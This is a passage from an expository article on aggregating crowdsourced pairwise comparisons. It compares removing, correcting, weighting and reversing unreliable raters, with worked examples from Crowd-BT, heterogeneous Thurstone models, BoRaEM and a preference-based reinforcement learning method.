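| Removal | They stop counting | They contain almost no information | Good votes disappear with the bad ones |
| Correction | They count after the organiser subtracts γ | The rater leans the same way on every pair | It does nothing about careless votes without a lean |
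| Weighting | They count for more or less | One number describes the rater's quality | Unusual taste looks like poor quality |
| Reversal | Each counts for the other item | The rater is reliably wrong | A dissenter's votes support the opposite view |

Removal suits the World College rater who clicked left 148 times and never right, but it also discards the good votes of people who were careless only some of the time. The 17 flagged raters in Human Age cast 1,645 votes, or 12% of the total. If they clicked their favoured side without looking only as often as needed to produce their uneven splits, and judged the other pairs properly, about 540 of those votes were good. By the same calculation, about 870 of the 2,008 votes in World College were good, and more than half of those good votes came from rater 320, who favoured the right side only slightly. Removing raters for their preferences, rather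 than for position bias, also removes minority views from the ranking.

### Correcting for position bias

Xu and colleagues keep the flagged raters and fit the scores again, this time with a position bias for each rater on the list:

minimise over θ and γ: Σ (y − (θ_left − θ_right) − γ)², with γ = 0 for every rater not on the list

The second fit is necessary because the knockoff filter's own estimates include the decoys.

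Rater 12 in Human Age, for example, has a γ of about −0.5. After the subtraction, each left click counts as +1.5 and each right click as −0.5. A left click, which goes against the rater's habit, therefore counts three times as much as a right click. This is sensible because the rater probably looked before clicking left.

Correction works less well for a rater who always clicks the same side. If γ is 1 and every vote is +1, subtracting γ leaves zeros, which least squares treats as ties between the two items. Ten such raters would halve every score in the earlier three-item example, just as ten random clickers would, so it is better to remove them. In the logistic model it hardly matters whether they are corrected or removed, because a large γ leaves their votes almost no influence on the scores.

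In Human Age the correction moved 13 of the 30 photographs, none by more than two places. Xu and colleagues compare the new order with the people's real ages. The numbers below identify the photographs, with the oldest person first:

| Places | Before correction | After correction | True order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 21, 11 | 11, 21 | 11, 21 |
| 11–13 | 6, 4, 22 | 22, 4, 6 | 22, 4, 6 |
| 17–18 | 8, 30 | 30, 8 | 30, 8 |
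| 20–24 | 13, 15, 25, 16, 2 | 25, 13, 2, 15, 16 | 25, 13, 16, 2, 15 |
| 26–27 | 1, 18 | 18, 1 | 18, 1 |

Ten of the 435 possible pairs changed order, nine of them for the better. Within the five groups, the number of correctly ordered pairs rose from 6 to 14 out of 16.

This is encouraging, but the new order is fragile. After the correction, nine of the ten pairs are less than 0.03 apart, roughly one standard error for such a gap. The printed scores for places 11 to 14 also contradict the printed order. Photograph 22 is 11th with a score of 0.1032, and photograph 17 is 14th with 0.1232. If the scores are right, two of the nine improvements disappear. Xu and colleagues do not report the result of removing the 17 raters, so the example does not show that correction is better than removal.

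### Giving each rater a weight

Correction only works when there is a specific bias to subtract. A more general approach is to weight each rater's votes by their estimated reliability, which doesn't require flagging raters first.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which gives each rater a probability η of reporting the true preference:

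P(rater prefers i to j) = η · f(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1 − η) · f(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here f is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. A rater with η = 1 follows that model exactly. With η = 0.5 the probability is always one half, so the rater's votes have no effect on the scores. With η = 0 the rater follows the reverse of the common ranking.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, start from a different idea. Each rater perceives an item's score plus some noise, and the noise is smaller for better raters. Dividing the noise by a reliability weight β gives two models:

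heterogeneous Bradley–Terry: P(rater prefers i to j) = f(β(θᵢ − θⱼ))

heterogeneous Thurstone: P(rater prefers i to j) = Φ(β(θᵢ − θⱼ)/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In August 2026 Shejole and colleagues published BoRaEM, which uses the first of these formulas but fits it differently. They describe β = 1 as an ideal rater, β = 0 as a random clicker and β = −1 as an adversary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the ideal rater makes mistakes on close pairs.

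For closely matched items, Crowd-BT behaves like the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model with β = 2η − 1. The two differ on easy pairs. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the better item:

| Score difference | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 77% | 86% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

Crowd-BT suits a rater who sometimes stops paying attention and so makes mistakes even on obvious pairs, while the heterogeneous model suits one who always pays attention but has trouble seeing fine differences. Under the heterogeneous model, a mistake on an obvious pair is very unlikely, so a single one lowers the rater's weight more than it would under Crowd-BT.

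### How the fit alternates between scores and weights

The organiser needs the scores to measure the raters and the raters' weights to fit the scores. All these methods therefore alternate, improving the scores with the weights fixed, then the weights with the scores fixed, until little changes. Each step is fairly easy, but the joint problem can have more than one solution, so the result can depend on the starting point.

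Crowd-BT starts by treating every rater as perfect. It adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps scores finite for items that win all their votes.

Jin and colleagues instead use gradient descent to reduce the error, and prove that the method converges if it starts close enough to the true values. Their error measure averages over each rater's votes and then over raters, so a rater with five votes has the same total weight as one with 500. An organiser may not want this when many raters cast only a few votes.

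BoRaEM has a direct formula for the weight. For each vote, let d be the winner's current score minus the loser's, and let κ = tanh(βd/2)/(2βd), or 1/4 if βd is zero. Then, summing over the rater's votes,

β = Σ d / (2 Σ κd²)

With the weights fixed, the new scores come from a single system of linear equations, as in least squares. Suppose the items A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and set κ to 1/4 for simplicity:

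| Rater's votes | Values of d | β | β with BoRaEM's default caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| B over A, B over C, A over C | −1, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 1, 1, −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B over A, C over B, C over A | −1, −1, −2 | −1.33 | −0.80 |

Weights can exceed 1 during a fit because only the product of the weight and the score difference affects the predictions. BoRaEM fixes the scale of the scores after each round and adjusts the weights to match.

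The last column comes from adding 1 to Σκd², which pulls a weight towards zero when there is little evidence. Newcomers therefore count for little until they have cast a reasonable number of votes. If the first rater voted the same way ten times as often, the cautious weight would be 1.25 instead of 0.80. For AI judges, Ba, Mancenido and Pan instead pull uncertain weights towards 1. That seems better where most newcomers are careful, while pulling weights towards zero, as BoRaEM does, seems better where many are not.

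### How much weighting helps

On real votes, the gains are small. Shejole and colleagues compared the methods on two collections with known answers. FaceAge has 250,249 votes from 4,091 raters on which of two people is older, and Passage is another version of the Reading Level data, with 11,763 votes from 624 raters. The figures are the share of item pairs that each method orders correctly:

| Method | FaceAge | Passage |
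|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The tiny gain on FaceAge is unsurprising, because its collectors had already removed raters who failed on pairs with large age gaps. On the reading data, weighting helps by one to two points. Chen and colleagues found a similar gain with 12,728 votes, where Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%. The weighted methods perform so similarly that speed may be a better reason to choose between them. On FaceAge, BoRaEM took about 7 seconds and Crowd-BT took 138.

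Weighting matters more when more of the raters are unreliable. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to both collections, in numbers from 10% to 80% of the original number of raters. At the highest level, spammers made up 44.4% of the crowd. Each spammer cast about as many votes as a typical real rater. In separate tests, the spammers clicked at random, favoured one side, voted for the worse item, or were an equal mixture of all three types.

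On FaceAge, BoRaEM and the two heterogeneous models consistently did best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Plain Bradley–Terry and two other methods that do not estimate each rater's reliability lost a lot of accuracy. On Passage, BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous models remained accurate. The paper is inconsistent about FactorBT, listing it among both the robust methods and those that perform worse.

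The advantage can disappear when votes are scarce. In a simulation with 500 raters, 100 items and no reversed raters, the plain methods were more accurate at low vote counts than BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model. The smallest test had 2,000 votes, or four per rater, which is too few to estimate a parameter for each rater.

Weighting also gives limited protection against a rater who manipulates votes on only one item. Suppose a rater compares every pair among ten evenly spaced items, always picks the fifth-placed item, and otherwise votes with the crowd. If κ is equal for all votes, this rater keeps 88% of the weight of someone who always votes with the crowd.

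### When a negative weight reverses the votes

A rater who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right. If a rater is right 10% of the time and votes for B, then

odds that A is better = odds before the vote × P(vote for B if A is better) / P(vote for B if B is better) = odds before the vote × 0.9/0.1

A vote for B from a rater who is right 10% of the time multiplies the odds for A by 9, as would a vote for A from a rater who is right 90% of the time. A vote from someone who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged. In the heterogeneous models, a negative β also reverses the vote, so a vote for B with β = −1 has the same effect on the scores as a vote for A with β = 1.

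This is a good way to rescue the work of someone who misread "older" as "younger". It is a terrible way to treat an honest dissenter. Return to the ten raters who mostly prefer A to B to C, and add six who sincerely and consistently prefer C to B to A:

| Pair | Votes as cast | After removing the six | After fully reversing the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8–8 | 8–2 | 14–2 |
| B against C | 7–9 | 7–3 | 13–3 |
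| A against C | 9–7 | 9–1 | 15–1 |

Removing the six raters hides their disagreement. Reversing their votes turns it into near-unanimous support for the order they reject. Each further vote they cast then strengthens that order, so they would serve their own views better by not voting.

Reversal can also reinforce the crowd's factual errors. If a rater who mostly votes in reverse is right about a pair that the crowd gets wrong, such as the 46- and 51-year-olds in Human Age, a negative weight turns that correct vote into another wrong one.

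### Which way up the ranking goes

In a weighted model, the votes alone do not determine which raters are right and which are reversed. Changing the sign of every score and every weight leaves β(θᵢ − θⱼ) the same, and so leaves every predicted probability the same. In Crowd-BT, the equivalent change flips the sign of the scores and replaces each η with 1 − η. A solution with a reliable majority and a few reversed raters therefore fits the data just as well as one with a reversed majority and a few reliable raters, however many votes there are.

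The organiser therefore has to assume that most raters are reliable. In practice, this assumption enters through the raters' starting weights. If these are equal, the first fit follows the crowd as a whole, and later rounds reinforce the direction of that fit, whether or not it is correct.

Counting raters is not enough, though. With six dissenters in the example above, the first fit puts A on top and the dissenters get negative weights. With seven, it puts C on top, the dissenters get positive weights, and anyone who voted A over B over C gets a negative one. The seven prevail over the other ten because they are perfectly consistent and the ten often disagree with each other. As a rough rule, the weights must have a positive sum when each is multiplied by the rater's number of votes. One reversed rater with 500 votes can cancel five reliable ones with 100 each.

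Chen and colleagues showed how badly this can go. They simulated 100 raters who cast 4,000 votes on 100 items, and varied the average η. The figures are the share of item pairs in the right order:

| Average η | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all raters start as perfect | Crowd-BT, start from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
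| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

In the fourth row, the usual start gives 10.9%, but reversing the ranking would give 89.1%. Crowd-BT had found a mostly correct order, but reversed. Setting each rater's starting η from their answers to five pairs with known answers solved the problem. The good result at an average of 0.50 was probably partly luck, since the usual start could settle on either direction in such an evenly balanced crowd.

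If the only unknown is whether the finished ranking is reversed, the organiser may not need to test every rater. It could be enough to check the ranking against a few pairs whose correct order is known, and reverse it if most are wrong. A ranking that orders 89% of pairs correctly would order most of five random pairs correctly about 99% of the time.

In some of BoRaEM's simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew the weights evenly from −1 to 1, so reversed raters were about as common as reliable ones, and still reported high accuracy. They also found the same accuracy whether every rater started with a positive weight or the equivalent negative one, although the negative start should produce an upside-down ranking. These results are puzzling because the published steps of the algorithm do not fix the direction of the ranking. Presumably the code or the scoring does.

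### Trusting, ignoring or flipping experts

Getting the direction of the scores right matters even more when a program learns from them. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, and people guide it by comparing two of its attempts. If the scores are reversed, the program learns to do the opposite of what people want.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply signed weights to this problem. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, uses the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry formula, with the score of an item replaced by a neural network's score for an attempt. They ran 200 simulations with each of several groups of four raters and counted how often the method found the right direction:

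| Raters | Large random starting scores | Equal starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

Random starting scores commit the method to a direction before it uses any votes. With equal starting scores, the majority sets the direction, even when it is wrong. Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversed raters in groups of ten. Starting from equal scores, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. Random raters made little difference, so reliable raters did not have to make up more than half of the group.

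TriTrust-PBRL was also tested on simulated robots, with three reliable raters and one whose preferences were reversed. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a program that received the true reward. An older method that trusts all raters equally had a success rate close to zero, and one that filters out suspicious votes succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL.

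A consistently reversed rater could be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, using two reliable raters, two random raters and one reversed rater led to an average reward of 533. Replacing the reversed rater with a third random one reduced the average to 263. With 3,000 comparisons, the gap had closed.

All of these raters were simulated, and the reversed ones applied the same reversal to every pair. When a simulated rater acted adversarially only a quarter or half of the time, the learned weight was near zero or slightly positive, so that rater's votes had little effect. The same would probably happen to a real person who misreads the question and notices halfway through, even though half of their votes are good and the other half could be corrected by flipping them.

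### What one number leaves out

Xu and colleagues objected in 2018 that models with a single quality score per rater treat each rater as a mixture of someone who follows the common ranking and someone who follows its reverse. One-sided clickers and random clickers follow neither, and they get a weight near zero. So does a dissenter whose ranking is unrelated to the crowd's. Giving the clickers so little weight does little harm to the final ranking, but the dissenter has real opinions, which the model discards as noise.

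A single quality number also loses information about partly careless raters. Suppose a rater clicks left without looking on 40% of pairs and is correct on 95% of the rest. This rater is correct on 77% of pairs overall, so with a single quality number, every vote multiplies the odds for the chosen item by 0.77/0.23, or 3.3. If the organiser knows about the habit, a vote for the right-hand item should multiply its odds by 19, and a vote for the left-hand item by only 2.3.

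The reply is that richer models need votes that many crowds do not have. In World College, a weight for each rater takes 340 numbers, while a full set of preference deviations takes about ten times as many numbers as there are votes. A reasonable compromise is to give each rater both a weight and a position bias:

P(left) = f(β(θ_left − θ_right) + γ)

This requires 680 numbers and separates raters who keep clicking the same side from those who click at random, but it still cannot represent a dissenter's own ranking. The organiser could estimate full personal rankings only for raters with enough votes.

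Even a single estimated slope per rater can be too uncertain to justify reversing that rater's votes. An ordinary World College rater with 26 votes and a true slope of 1 on the common scores would get a negative estimate about 1.5% of the time. Among 340 such raters, about five would have their votes reversed by chance, and the risk would be higher for raters with fewer votes.

It would be safer to reverse a rater's votes only when a confidence interval for the rater's weight lies entirely below zero and the question has a factual answer. On a matter of taste, a negative weight shows only that the rater disagrees with the crowd. Setting negative weights to zero would at least stop dissenters' votes from counting against their own views, but giving those votes full weight is fairer if the raters pass an attention check.

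### Pay, notice and appeal

Xu and colleagues note that organisers usually pay raters a fixed amount per answer, right or wrong. Organisers therefore have an obvious reason to withhold pay from flagged raters, but the case for doing so is much weaker than the case for discounting their votes. A list of 17 flagged raters that meets a 10% false discovery target can easily include one or two innocent people. Discounting their votes by mistake loses a little information from the ranking, which the organiser can recover by rerunning the fit, whereas withholding their pay denies them money for work they did.

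A low or negative weight is an especially poor reason to withhold pay, since a careful rater who honestly disagrees with the others can receive one. Before penalising a rater, an organiser should show them the evidence, such as a count of left and right clicks, and let them respond, since the interface may have caused the pattern.

An appeal can also produce new evidence. The organiser could invite the rater to judge another 47 pairs with the sides randomised, which is usually enough to detect a 70:30 preference for one side. The new votes are a fairer test than the original ones, because the organiser picked this rater out of the crowd for having an unusual record.
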